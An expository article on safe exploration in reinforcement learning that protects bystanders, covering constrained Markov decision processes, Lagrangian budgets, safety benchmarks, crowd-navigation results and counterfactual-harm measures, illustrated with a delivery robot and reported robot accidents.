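# Protecting Other Agents from a Learning System's Exploration

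## Exploration and the others it can affect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. To find anything better than its current behaviour, it must sometimes take actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Researchers call this exploration, and they call the effort to do it without serious harm safe exploration. Much of the early work focused on harm to the machine itself, such as a robot helicopter crashing while learning to fly or a rover driving into a crater and getting stuck. But people, other robots and other AI systems often share the machine's surroundings, and an exploratory action can hurt them even when it does not damage the machine.

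Suppose a delivery robot carries groceries along a busy pavement. It has nearly always kept to the kerb, where lamp posts and parked bicycles slow it down. The strip beside the shopfronts might be faster, or it might be crowded with people backing out of doors with their hands full. The robot has almost no data on that strip, and the direct way to get some is to drive down it.

### Learning by trial and error

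At each moment the robot is in a state, s, which consists of its position, speed, battery charge and sensor readings of the pavement ahead. It picks an action, a, such as steering left or waiting, and then receives a reward, r, perhaps a point for a completed delivery minus a small amount for every second on the road. The policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the same letters, as does most of the field.

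Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The designer multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The value function V(s) is that expected total from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A robot with accurate Q values can choose the action with the highest Q without planning further ahead.

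Adding a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each possible next state, produces a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The model does not by itself represent anyone else's interests. A pedestrian can appear in s, because the camera detects her, and in T, because she moves, but she appears in the reward r only if a designer includes her.

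The robot doesn't have accurate Q values at the start. Suppose it scores each trip between 0 and 1. A hundred trips along the kerb have averaged 0.70, and its one trip along the shopfronts, behind a slow dog-walker, scored 0.40. If the robot always takes the option that looks best, it will never travel along the shopfronts again, even if the true average there is 0.85.

*Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reviews the usual methods of exploration. The simplest is ε-greedy, in which the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With ε at 5 percent and one decision a second, it makes about three random moves a minute. Upper-confidence-bound methods seek out uncertainty more deliberately, by picking the action with the largest value of Q(a) + √(−ln k / 2N(a)), where N(a) is the number of times the agent has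 tried the action and k is a constant. With k at 0.05, the kerb scores 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82 and the shopfronts score 0.40 + 1.22 = 1.62, so the robot goes to the shopfronts. The square-root term, or bonus, depends only on the count, so it is the same whether the strip is empty or full of small children.

Learning of this kind also takes a lot of practice. Hao and colleagues note that Agent57, the first system to beat average human scores on all 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark, needed several orders of magnitude more interactions than people do. The extra practice uses electricity in a video game, but it would give a system learning on a pavement more chances to run into somebody.

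### Bystanders, users, subjects and teammates

Here, a bystander is a person, robot or AI system that the learning agent's actions affect, that did not choose to take part, and whose interests are not part of the agent's task. The customer waiting for her groceries is a user, not a bystander, because the robot's reward depends on serving her and so reflects her interests at least roughly. If the operator gives half the households in a district a robot with a new warning sound and compares complaints, those households are experimental subjects, because the operator picked them and can, in principle, ask their permission or record what happened to them. A second robot from the same fleet, working for the same total reward, is a teammate, so a collision with it lowers the learner's own score.

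The man walking past has none of these connections. The reward has no term for him, and nobody has his name on a list.

People move between these roles. The customer becomes a bystander when she goes for a walk and meets somebody else's robot. An employee paid to walk behind the robot chose to take part, to the extent that people choose their jobs. A rival firm's robot on the same pavement is also a bystander, though whether damage to it matters for its own sake or only for its owner's is a separate question.

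### Where the learning happens

The same robot can meet people under quite different conditions, and reports of robot accidents often run them together:

- Learning in simulation. The agent explores, but the pedestrians are software and nobody gets hurt. The risk comes later, if the simulated pedestrians behaved unlike real ones.
- Learning in the world. The policy changes with its results, and exploratory actions land on real people.
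- Testing a fixed policy. Developers freeze the policy and send the robot out to measure how well it does. The robot has stopped experimenting, but the company has not.
- Deployment. A fixed policy does its job, and people meet whatever faults remain in it.

A crash in Tallinn is an example of the last of these. At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a robot operated by the delivery-robot company Starship Technologies drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship's head of operations said bright advertising boards and traffic lights had confused the robot's sensors, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. Accounts differ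 on what the robot did next. In *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, Loštšin (2026) reported for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR that it left before the police arrived. Starship responded that its telemetry shows the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

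None of these accounts suggests that the robot was exploring. It misread a signal, which can happen to a machine that never tries anything new, and safer exploration on the street would probably not have helped the passengers.

A designer can require expected harm to stay under a limit for the final policy only, or for every policy the agent runs during training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the stricter requirement and points out that many established algorithms meet the limit only once learning has converged and may break it before then. A guarantee that covers only the final policy doesn't protect people who encounter the agent early in training.

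Deployment and learning in the world can overlap in practice. After the crash involving the bus, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. The crash changed the fleet's behaviour, although the company did the learning. A firm that retrains its robots every month on the previous month's trips falls somewhere between the two categories, and pedestrians have no way to tell whether the robots they meet are part of a learning process.

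### What can happen to a bystander

Injury is the obvious harm and the one that reaches the newspapers. Besides the Tallinn passengers there is an Arizona woman whose lawsuit alleges that a delivery robot struck her repeatedly, as Cortright (2026) reports in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*. Other harms leave less of a trace:

- Lost options. At the end of August 2026 several robots of the company Coco clustered on a Chicago pavement and crowded a runner's route. The company put it down to a deployment error that made them all reroute at once, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). For a runner this is a nuisance. For someone in a wheelchair a blocked pavement can end the trip.
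- Lost resources, meaning time, money, property, or for another machine a charging point or network capacity.
- False beliefs. If a robot has stopped at the kerb every evening for a month, drivers come to count on it. One exploratory dash across the road makes that belief wrong at the worst moment, and afterwards they may trust no robot at all.
- Disturbed learning. Another firm's robot may be learning the same street. If its neighbour keeps trying odd manoeuvres, it learns how people and robots move around an experiment, and the lesson is out of date when the experiment stops.

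A bumper sensor detects some injuries but no other kinds of harm, so a learner that relies only on its own sensors will treat many harmful trials as harmless.

### Four ways to model someone else

For the robot to take account of a woman walking towards it, its designer has to choose how to represent her. That choice largely determines which of these harms the robot can recognize.

A pedestrian can be modelled as an obstacle, a region that the robot must not enter. Vignola and colleagues illustrate their method with a car that must reach a goal without hitting tyres, and the same mathematics could represent a pedestrian instead of a tyre. This assumes that the sensors can locate the pedestrian, that contact is the only harm, and that she won't react to the robot in any way that matters.

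She can also be part of the environment's random dynamics. The transition function T then includes, say, a 20 percent chance that she steps left. The robot can learn such frequencies from experience without representing her as a person. This assumes that the frequencies stay constant. Hao and colleagues describe the same approach in groups of learning agents, where each agent treats the others as part of the environment. Its known weakness is that the environment keeps changing as the others learn.

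A third option gives her a policy of her own, π_h(b | s), the probability that she does b in state s. The robot then predicts her action first and the joint result afterwards:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_h(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

where P gives the probability of the next state once both have acted. The formula also shows that, as long as π_h never changes, a designer can fold her back into the random dynamics and lose nothing in prediction. What the explicit version offers is a place to write down what she was trying to do and whether the robot got in her way. The cost is an assumption that her habits stay as they are, however strangely the robot behaves.

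A Markov game can instead model the pedestrian as a player who adapts. It extends the decision process to several agents, each with its own actions and its own reward, which may depend on what everyone does. The pedestrian might learn to avoid the street, or learn that the robot always gives way and step in front of it. The modeller has to specify what she wants and how she learns, and the number of joint moves grows quickly with the number of agents. A robot and ten pedestrians with five possible moves each have 5¹¹, or nearly 49 million, joint moves at every step. Each player maximises its own reward, so a robot that knows exactly how much she dislikes being crowded may still crowd her.

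The Tallinn passengers are a hard test for all of these. The robot never touched them, but they fell because the bus driver braked in reaction to it. A model that treats the bus as a moving obstacle leaves out their injuries, even if it predicts the bus's path perfectly. A model that explicitly includes the driver could predict the braking, but someone would still have had to think of including the passengers standing behind him.

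### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) gave one of the early formal accounts of safety during exploration in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They challenged an assumption called ergodicity, on which guarantees for exploration algorithms commonly rested. It holds when some policy leads from any state to any other, so that the agent can eventually recover from every mistake. (*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the stricter definition for Markov chains, which also rules out getting trapped in a cycle.) The assumption is false for most physical machines. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't take off again.

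They proposed instead that the agent explore only where it is likely to be able to return. Given a home state and a safety level δ, an exploration policy is δ-safe if, after a recall signal at a random time, some return policy can bring the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the environments the agent still considers possible. The agent must use the same return policy across all those environments. If the way home is to the left in half of them and to the right in the other half, the agent knows that a way home exists but not which direction to take.

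They also showed that safety can't be defined by a list of safe states and actions. Risk can build up with repeated visits, so the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that it can compute, which sometimes rules out safe moves.

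In their largest experiment, a simulated rover mapped a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get trapped in craters. Its score measured how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed. With no safety constraint, the rover got stuck in a crater early and scored 3,214. It scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. Both constrained runs more than doubled the unconstrained score because a stuck rover can't gather new information. This is a strong argument for protecting the machine, and it rests on the machine's own goal of exploring.

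These experiments include no other agents, and the argument weakens once one is added. If the delivery robot has only two places to go, home and the shopfront strip, and can always get back, its own world is ergodic, and every policy is safe at every δ under the 2012 definition. With a frail man on the strip, each pass might carry a 10 percent chance of startling him into a fall that breaks his hip. The robot still gets home every time. But if "home" means that the robot is home and the man is unhurt, the robot cannot return there after a fall. The probability of return is 0.90 after one pass, 0.59 after five and 0.35 after ten, so a safety level of 0.95 forbids even the first pass. The two versions use the same mathematics and differ only in whether the designer included the man's condition in the state.

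That repair creates another difficulty, because the man will walk on whatever the robot does, and a rule requiring him to return to the same paving stone would forbid every trip. The designer has to decide which facts about him the robot must leave unchanged (his hip, presumably his shopping, perhaps his willingness to use the street) and which may change.

### The 2016 problem statement and after

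In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They note that common exploration rules such as ε-greedy make no attempt to avoid such dangers. More sophisticated methods might do worse, since a bad plan followed consistently can do more damage than a random action. Hard-coded overrides work when the designers know in advance the few things that can go wrong, which is roughly true when flying a helicopter but not when moving along a pavement. Asking a human to approve each risky action also has limits, because the agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to keep up.

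"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists side effects and safe exploration as separate problems. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path if that saves time. This side effect will occur even after the robot has learned perfectly, because the fault is in the objective. Safe exploration concerns the damage an agent does while it is still learning how the world works, which can happen even if its objective is fine. Both problems can harm bystanders, and fixing one does not fix the other.

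"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalizing an agent for changing its environment as one remedy for side effects. The crudest version penalizes the distance between the present state and the starting state, which would lead the agent to resist all change, including change caused by other agents. The paper adds that side effects are only a proxy for what matters, which is externalities, the effects of an activity on those who are not party to it. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it. The real aim would be to understand the other agents, including humans, and "make sure our actions don't harm their interests". The paper considers practical systems a long way from that.

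A later paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), bears on how much exploration anyone should ask for. It studies agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. It proves that, unless near-maximal reward for ever is actually on offer, with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Such an agent keeps trying everything because it can never rule out that one more attempt at something would unlock maximal reward for ever, since some computable world fits all its past data and works that way. If a course of action keeps being available and has at least some fixed probability ε of causing an event, then the probability of avoiding that event in n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

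Their example of an event is the destruction of the agent, but the theorem covers any event that can be expressed in terms of the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. One such event is "the robot injures a pedestrian in view of its camera". The robot would either cause such an injury or become unable to, for example because it had broken down or people had stopped using the street. This is a weak forecast about real delivery robots, because they run for a limited time and nobody guarantees their optimality in every computable world. It is much stronger as an objection to the goal of exploring until nothing is left to learn. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent that lets a mentor, possibly a human, make its exploratory choices, and that in the long run does at least as well as the mentor. The safety of bystanders during exploration then depends largely on how careful the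 mentor is.

Without a mentor, the learner needs another source of prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues state that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without such knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe while assuming nothing about how the world responds. Their guarantees assume a rough model with a known error bound, built for instance from a simulator or old data, and at least one policy that keeps expected harm under the limit in every world within that bound. The delivery robot would therefore need to know one acceptable way down the pavement before its first experiment, and its model would already have to include the pedestrians' reactions.

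## Counting harm to others as a cost with a limit

The delivery robot's reward can stay as it is if the designer records harm to pedestrians as a separate cost and puts an upper limit on it. A Markov decision process with one or more limited costs is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argued that research on safe exploration should adopt the CMDP as its standard model. They rejected the older rule of exploring only where the agent can return, because it forbids good irreversible actions, such as handing over a bag of groceries, along with bad ones.

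At each step of a CMDP the agent receives a reward r and costs c₁, …, c_k. Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of policy π over one trip, and J_i(π) the expected total of cost c_i. The agent's problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every i,

where d_i is the budget that a human sets for cost i. In words, the agent looks for the highest-earning policy among those whose expected harm stays within every budget.

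Suppose the only cost is 1 each time the robot passes within half a metre of somebody (an intrusion) and 0 otherwise. A budget of 0.1 then allows an average of one intrusion every ten trips. Because the limit applies to the average, a trip with five intrusions is acceptable if the next 49 have none. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, such as a cap on the probability of a very bad trip or a separate cap in every state, but most experiments use the plain average.

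### From a limit to a price

Reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise one number, and a CMDP has at least two. The usual way to combine them is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a weight of zero or more that converts cost into lost reward:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The algorithm changes the policy to make L larger and changes λ to make L smaller. When the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and λ goes up. When the policy is under budget, λ comes down, though never below zero. Training repeats three steps:

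1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of trips and records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of r − λc, so that each intrusion counts as a loss of λ points.
3. The algorithm compares the batch's average cost, C, with the budget and replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η sets the speed of adjustment.

Suppose the fast route along the shopfronts earns 10 points a trip and causes 0.4 intrusions on average. The slow route along the kerb earns 6 points and causes none. The budget is 0.1 intrusions per trip on average. If the robot takes the fast route on a share q of its trips, it causes an average of 0.4q intrusions per trip, so the largest share the budget allows is a quarter. At that share, the robot earns an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points a trip.

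That mix is stable only if the two routes have equal value after the penalty for intrusions, which requires 10 − 0.4λ = 6, or λ = 10. λ also measures how much reward the operator would gain from a looser budget. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 lets the fast share rise to 27.5 percent and the average reward to 7.1, a gain of 0.1 points for 0.01 extra intrusions, or 10 points per intrusion.

The algorithm can find this value of the multiplier λ without anyone knowing it in advance. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 1, and the algorithm updates λ after every ten trips. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that the robot always takes the route that looks better at the current λ and that every batch matches its long-run average. Each fast batch is 0.3 over budget, so λ rises by 0.3 each time and passes 10 after 34 batches. The robot then switches to the kerb, where each batch is 0.1 under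 budget and λ drifts back down. From then on it alternates between one fast batch and three slow ones, so the average over time has the right mix even though no single batch does.

### The harm that comes before the right price

In those first 34 batches the robot made 340 trips and caused about 136 intrusions, while the budget would have allowed 34. This robot already knew what each route earned and how often it led to intrusions, which a real learner has to find out. If a learner explores for 1,000 trips, split evenly between the two routes, the 500 fast trips cause about 200 intrusions, twice what the budget permits for 1,000 trips. It could still meet a limit on the final policy, because that limit only requires it to settle on the right mix afterwards.

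The designer could instead start λ high, say at 50. The robot would keep to the kerb while λ fell by 0.1 per batch, and would not try the shopfronts for about 4,000 trips. Pedestrians would be better off, but the operator would lose about a point a trip. This works only if the designer already knows that the kerb is harmless. Ray and colleagues accept that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

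### One resident's doorstep

Now suppose the fast route is narrow at just one point, where a resident's front door opens straight onto the pavement. With the best mix, 1,000 trips include 250 fast ones and about 100 intrusions, all affecting this resident. The average is still 0.1 intrusions per trip, so the robot meets its constraint.

A CMDP can prevent this because it allows any number of costs. A designer can give each person i a cost c_i, a budget d_i and a multiplier λ_i. If the street has twenty residents and the designer divides the old budget equally, each resident's budget is 0.005 intrusions per trip. The robot may then use the fast route on only 1.25 percent of its trips, and it earns 6.05 points on average. The woman suffers about five intrusions instead of 100 in every 1,000 trips.

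If there were twenty equally fast alleys, each running past a different door, the robot could use each for 1.25 percent of its trips. It would then earn 7 points again, with about five intrusions per resident. Per-person budgets therefore cost the operator nothing when the robot can spread the harm around, and nearly the whole benefit of the fast route when one person is always in the way. (Spreading harm evenly isn't obviously fair either, a question that also arises when online platforms divide experiments among groups of users.)

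Separate budgets for each person are harder to run than a single budget. The robot has to know whom it is passing, and using face recognition to do this is itself an intrusion. A budget for each address or stretch of pavement avoids the need to identify people but doesn't protect someone who walks the whole street every day. It also takes many trips to check whether the robot is keeping to a small budget. If a resident suffers intrusions at twice her permitted rate, there is still about a 13 percent chance that the robot's records will show none in the first 200 trips.

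### Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues released a set of simulated test tasks with their paper. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced the tasks and gave the aim as algorithms that are safe both during and after learning. In each task, a robot (a simple point, a car or a four-legged machine) moves to a target, presses buttons or pushes a box in a cluttered area. The clutter includes danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and "gremlins", which are moving objects the robot must not touch. By default, an unsafe step has a cost of 1 and a safe step has a cost of 0. The cost limit in the experiments was 25 per 1,000-step episode.

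The gremlins are the closest thing in Safety Gym to other agents, and they appear in six of the 18 tasks with constraints. They represent people poorly because the robot can harm them only through contact. A near miss adds no cost, and neither would crowding one into a corner. The software reports a separate cost for each kind of object, which is the structure that per-person budgets need, but Ray and colleagues combined these costs into a single constraint for their tests.

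Ray and colleagues compared constrained methods with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm that ignored costs in these tests. Averaged over the 18 tasks, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier finished training with only 2.6 percent of plain PPO's excess over the cost limit. But it earned only 24 percent of plain PPO's reward, and almost none with the four-legged robot. Over the whole of training, which includes harm done during learning, it still incurred about a quarter of plain PPO's total cost. Constrained Policy Optimization, which is designed to enforce the limit at every update, earned 78 percent of plain PPO's reward, but its excess over the limit was 59 percent of plain PPO's.

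Researchers still use these tasks. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) tests its method on modified versions of several of them, including two of the button tasks for which Ray and colleagues introduced gremlins. In the largest recent comparison, *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues trained seven cost-aware methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps each and again with a budget of 25. PPO with a multiplier kept its final policy within budget in 96 percent of the 24 task-and-level combinations, against 12 percent for plain PPO, but it had the highest reward of the safe methods in only two. A method called P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent breaks the limit, had the highest reward in eight but was over budget in 29 percent.

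The same experiments show that a final score can leave out large overshoots earlier in training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods through training on the easiest level. On a task where a simulated humanoid must run below a speed limit, all four ended within budget, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average overshoot on that task was larger than the budget itself. On two navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the budget, because the agent had to discover which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it.

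Averages over episodes can also hide bad episodes. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), PPO with a multiplier learned to drive a simulated car to a target. It exceeded the limit in 20.8 percent of test episodes and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2 percent, so most violations were large. Adding safety signals from a model that interprets images and text made no detectable difference. The method in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also failed on the car-reaching task, although its violations were negligible on the other tasks in the same family.

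Part of the difficulty may be how the designer counts harm. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores harm at each step through a survival condition instead of adding it up over an episode. On eight tasks, its methods could substantially reduce violations while keeping rewards competitive, but doing well on this step-by-step measure did not guarantee that the agent would stay within the usual limit on total harm per episode.

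### A budget for crowding pedestrians

Few of these tests include anything like a person, but *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on simulated pedestrians. Its robot had to cross a 12-by-12-metre area containing 20 walkers, who often changed direction without warning. The walkers could not see the robot and never made way for it. Yao and colleagues chose this so that the robot would not learn to exploit people's politeness.

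The robot predicted where each walker would go and drew buffers around the walker's present position and the next two predicted ones. It widened the buffers around the predicted positions when its recent predictions had been poor. The cost at each step was 2.5 times the robot's deepest intrusion into any buffer, in metres. The budget was 0.4 per trip, or about 16 centimetres of intrusion in total. The multiplier started at 0.1 and rose whenever the average cost of recent trips exceeded the budget.

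Yao and colleagues also trained one learner with the same intrusion signal as a fixed penalty and another with a limit on collisions instead. The table compares these with ORCA, an older system that follows hand-written avoidance rules, and CrowdNav++, the best previous learned method. In the last column, a fifth of the walkers could move faster than any in training.

| Method | Trips with a collision | Time spent intruding | Trip time | Collisions with rushing walkers |
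|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 27.5% | 1.1% | 22.8 s | 35.0% |
| CrowdNav++ | 13.2% | 7.7% | 14.1 s | 28.1% |
| Fixed penalty on intrusion | 5.1% | 6.7% | 13.5 s | 19.5% |
| Limit on collisions | 5.7% | 4.7% | 19.9 s | 17.3% |
| Limit on intrusion (SoNIC) | 2.9% | 2.7% | 17.5 s | 12.8% |

The robot collided least under the limit on intrusion, but its trips were 30 percent longer than under the fixed penalty. This is good evidence that a designer can get a safer policy by writing at least one interest of pedestrians, not being crowded, as a cost. It doesn't prove that limits beat penalties in general, because the comparison tested only one penalty weight and another might have done better.

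ORCA intruded on people less than any other method in the table but hit them most often, so time spent intruding is not a reliable measure of danger across different kinds of robot. The cost also counts only the deepest intrusion at each step, so crowding three people at once can produce the same cost as crowding one.

Yao and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation, then ran it without further training on a small wheeled robot, which made its way through groups of people on an outdoor terrace. The robot sometimes failed when its detector missed somebody.

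### Penalties and limits

A fixed penalty is a multiplier that never changes. In the two-route example, a penalty of 9 points per intrusion leaves the fast route worth 6.4, so the robot always takes it and causes four times the permitted harm. A penalty of 11 leaves the fast route worth 5.6, so the robot never takes it and earns only 6. At exactly 10, both routes are worth 6 and the robot has no preference. No fixed penalty reliably produces the mix that the designer wanted. More generally, Ray and colleagues point out that a designer who knows how much harm is tolerable can't work out the matching penalty without training the agent and observing how much harm it causes.

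A fixed penalty and a budget also behave differently when the stakes change. Suppose the fast route earns 18 points a trip in the week before Christmas. With the penalty fixed at 11, the route is now worth 13.6 and the robot always takes it. Under a budget, the permitted harm stays at 0.1 per trip and the penalty rises to 30 to keep it there. The budget is clearly better for the people at the shopfronts, because their exposure doesn't depend on how much a delivery is worth to someone else.

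Once the policy is within the limit, though, λ can fall to zero, and the robot then has no reason to avoid an intrusion even when doing so would not reduce its reward. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. That is plausible for the temperature of a motor, but much less so for a pedestrian, who is no better off because the robot was still under its limit. Adding a small fixed penalty on top of the limit would fix this. SoNIC already combines a 20-point penalty for collisions in the reward with a separate limit on intrusion.

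Critics of constrained learning object that somebody still has to do the difficult work of describing the harm correctly. Ray and colleagues answer that a separate cost is at least easier to reuse. The instruction "do not physically strike a human" applies whether the robot is delivering groceries or assembling furniture, while the reward for one task is of little use for the other. This seems right for striking people, but it works less well for harms that depend on the setting, such as blocking a narrow pavement.

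### Accidents too rare to learn from

Serious injuries, unlike intrusions, happen too rarely for a learner to count. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, showed that this rarity creates a statistical problem that no choice of penalty can solve.

Suppose a trip ends in an accident with probability p and scores −r when it does, while all other trips score between −1 and 1. The accident penalty lowers the average score by pr. If pr is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy that saves a little time on most trips can score higher than a careful one. To make accidents rarer than p, the designer must therefore set r well above 1/p.

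Now consider the variance of the score R, which is E[R²] − (E[R])². Accidents alone contribute pr² to E[R²]. The average score can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). So

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²,

which is approximately pr² when p is small and r is large. With r above 1/p, the variance is larger than r itself.

For a delivery robot with p at one in 10,000 and r at 100,000, the expected penalty is 10 points a trip, enough to outweigh any gain from haste. The variance is about a million, so the standard deviation is about 1,000 points, while the scores of ordinary trips differ by at most 2. To estimate the average score to within about one point, the robot would need a million trips, and about 100 of them would injure somebody. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in a direction estimated from noisy samples, and with this much variance the estimate is almost pure noise. The usual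 remedy, subtracting a baseline from the score, only moves the noise into the estimate of the baseline. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were considering cars, for which p is nearer one in a billion.

Recording the accident as a separate cost means the designer no longer has to choose r, but the learner still has to estimate how often accidents happen, and the multiplier λ must rise until λc is about as large and as noisy as the old penalty.

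Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting intrusions, which happen far more often than collisions. In their tests this worked better than limiting collisions directly, but it depends on intrusions and collisions rising and falling together, and ORCA's results show that they don't always. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take safety out of the learning altogether. The learned part of their policy chooses only the car's goals, such as its target speed, its position in the lane and which vehicles to let through. A planner that does not learn then finds the best path that satisfies hard rules, such as never being close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same moment. This design is similar to a shield, a component that checks each action before the robot takes it.

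### Prohibitions without a price

A budget on average harm permits behavior that most people would want to rule out. If running somebody over counts as 100 units of harm, a policy that deliberately does so once in every 100,000 trips adds only 0.001 to the average harm per trip, which is well within a budget of 0.1.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that AI systems should treat some acts as forbidden whatever the benefits. His agent ranks its options by how badly each is expected to violate a duty, such as the duty not to kill, and considers other benefits only to break ties, so no number of quick deliveries can make up for a killing. He argues that if a system concludes that killing millions of people would be worthwhile, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a real exception. A finite penalty gives weaker protection in that case, because a system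 that badly overestimates the benefits will accept almost any penalty.

He also applies the idea to exploration. Extremely harmful acts are very unlikely to be the best thing to do, so an agent that never tries them misses very little. But such a ban, like hard-coded overrides, covers only the dangers that a designer can name in advance.

Risk is the main difficulty for any absolute rule. Nearly every trip carries some tiny chance of killing somebody, so a ban on all such risk would keep the robot in its depot. In Barrington's solution, the agent calculates the expected violation and rounds it to the nearest multiple of a chosen unit. If the unit is 0.001 deaths and a trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of one death, the risk rounds to zero and the trip may go ahead. The same chance of killing a billion people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, so it would not round to zero, whereas an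 agent that ignored small probabilities would disregard it.

But each of a million such trips would be permitted, and together they would cause one expected death. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent accumulates risk. An agent that tracks its risk this way behaves much like one with a lifetime budget, so in practice his proposal is closer to a CMDP than the word "absolutist" suggests. The important remaining difference is that his limit applies to each act, while a CMDP's applies to an average.

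The case for trade-offs is that delivery and learning to deliver better both have value. Reducing risk slightly can also mean losing a lot of reward. When Tomilin and colleagues cut the budget in their tests from 25 to 15, the agent lost much more reward than it gained when they raised the budget from 25 to 35. It would be sensible to ban the few acts that are terrible, easy to describe and almost never necessary, and to set budgets for everyday frictions such as near passes. But Barrington notes that a badly worded ban invites loopholes, and a rule against crossing at a red light would not have saved the bus passengers in Tallinn if, as the company says, the robot's sensors were confused.

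### Counting only the harm the robot caused

A budget of zero also means that λ can never fall. If a child runs into the robot's path so suddenly that no robot could stop in time, the collision still counts as a cost and raises λ permanently. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) point out in *Do No Harm* that a multiplier which keeps rising over unavoidable violations eventually destabilises learning. They propose counting only counterfactual harm, meaning harm beyond what a safe default policy would have caused in the same circumstances.

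Leaving out discounting, their measure at each state is

H = E[max(0, G_π − max(0, G_μ))],

where G_π is the worst violation from that moment on under the learned policy π, and G_μ is the worst violation under the default policy μ. Suppose the default is to brake as hard as possible, and the violation is the speed of impact. If braking would still have hit the child at 1 metre per second and the robot hits her at 3, the harm is 2. If the robot also hits her at 1, the harm is zero. It is zero again if the robot swerves and misses her, so a rescue earns no credit that could pay for an injury elsewhere.

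The comparison has to be between the two policies in the same circumstances, not between their averages. Suppose the learned policy avoids a crash on dry ground that braking would not avoid, but causes an equally bad crash on wet ground that braking would prevent. If dry and wet ground are equally common, the two policies cause the same harm on average. The person hit on wet ground is still worse off because of the learned policy, and H includes this harm.

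Vaskov and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated vehicles, each from 20,000 random starting points. A rover had to drive round a U-shaped corridor on ground of uncertain grip, and from half of its starting points the default policy could not stay safe. The best counterfactual version caused harm in 2 percent of the rover's runs, against 4 to 10 percent for methods with no counterfactual comparison. For a lorry parking with a trailer, the figures were 11 percent and 16 to 23 percent. The extra calculation lengthened training by 5 and 25 percent respectively. Neither test included other agents, and both relied on a simulator that could replay each moment with the same random disturbances.

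How much harm to bystanders is counted depends heavily on the default. If the default is to stop and stay put, a robot that blocks a wheelchair user's path does no counterfactual harm, because the default would have blocked it too. The comparison also starts with the robot already on the pavement, so it leaves out whether people would have been better off with no robot there. A resident who never wanted one might prefer that comparison.

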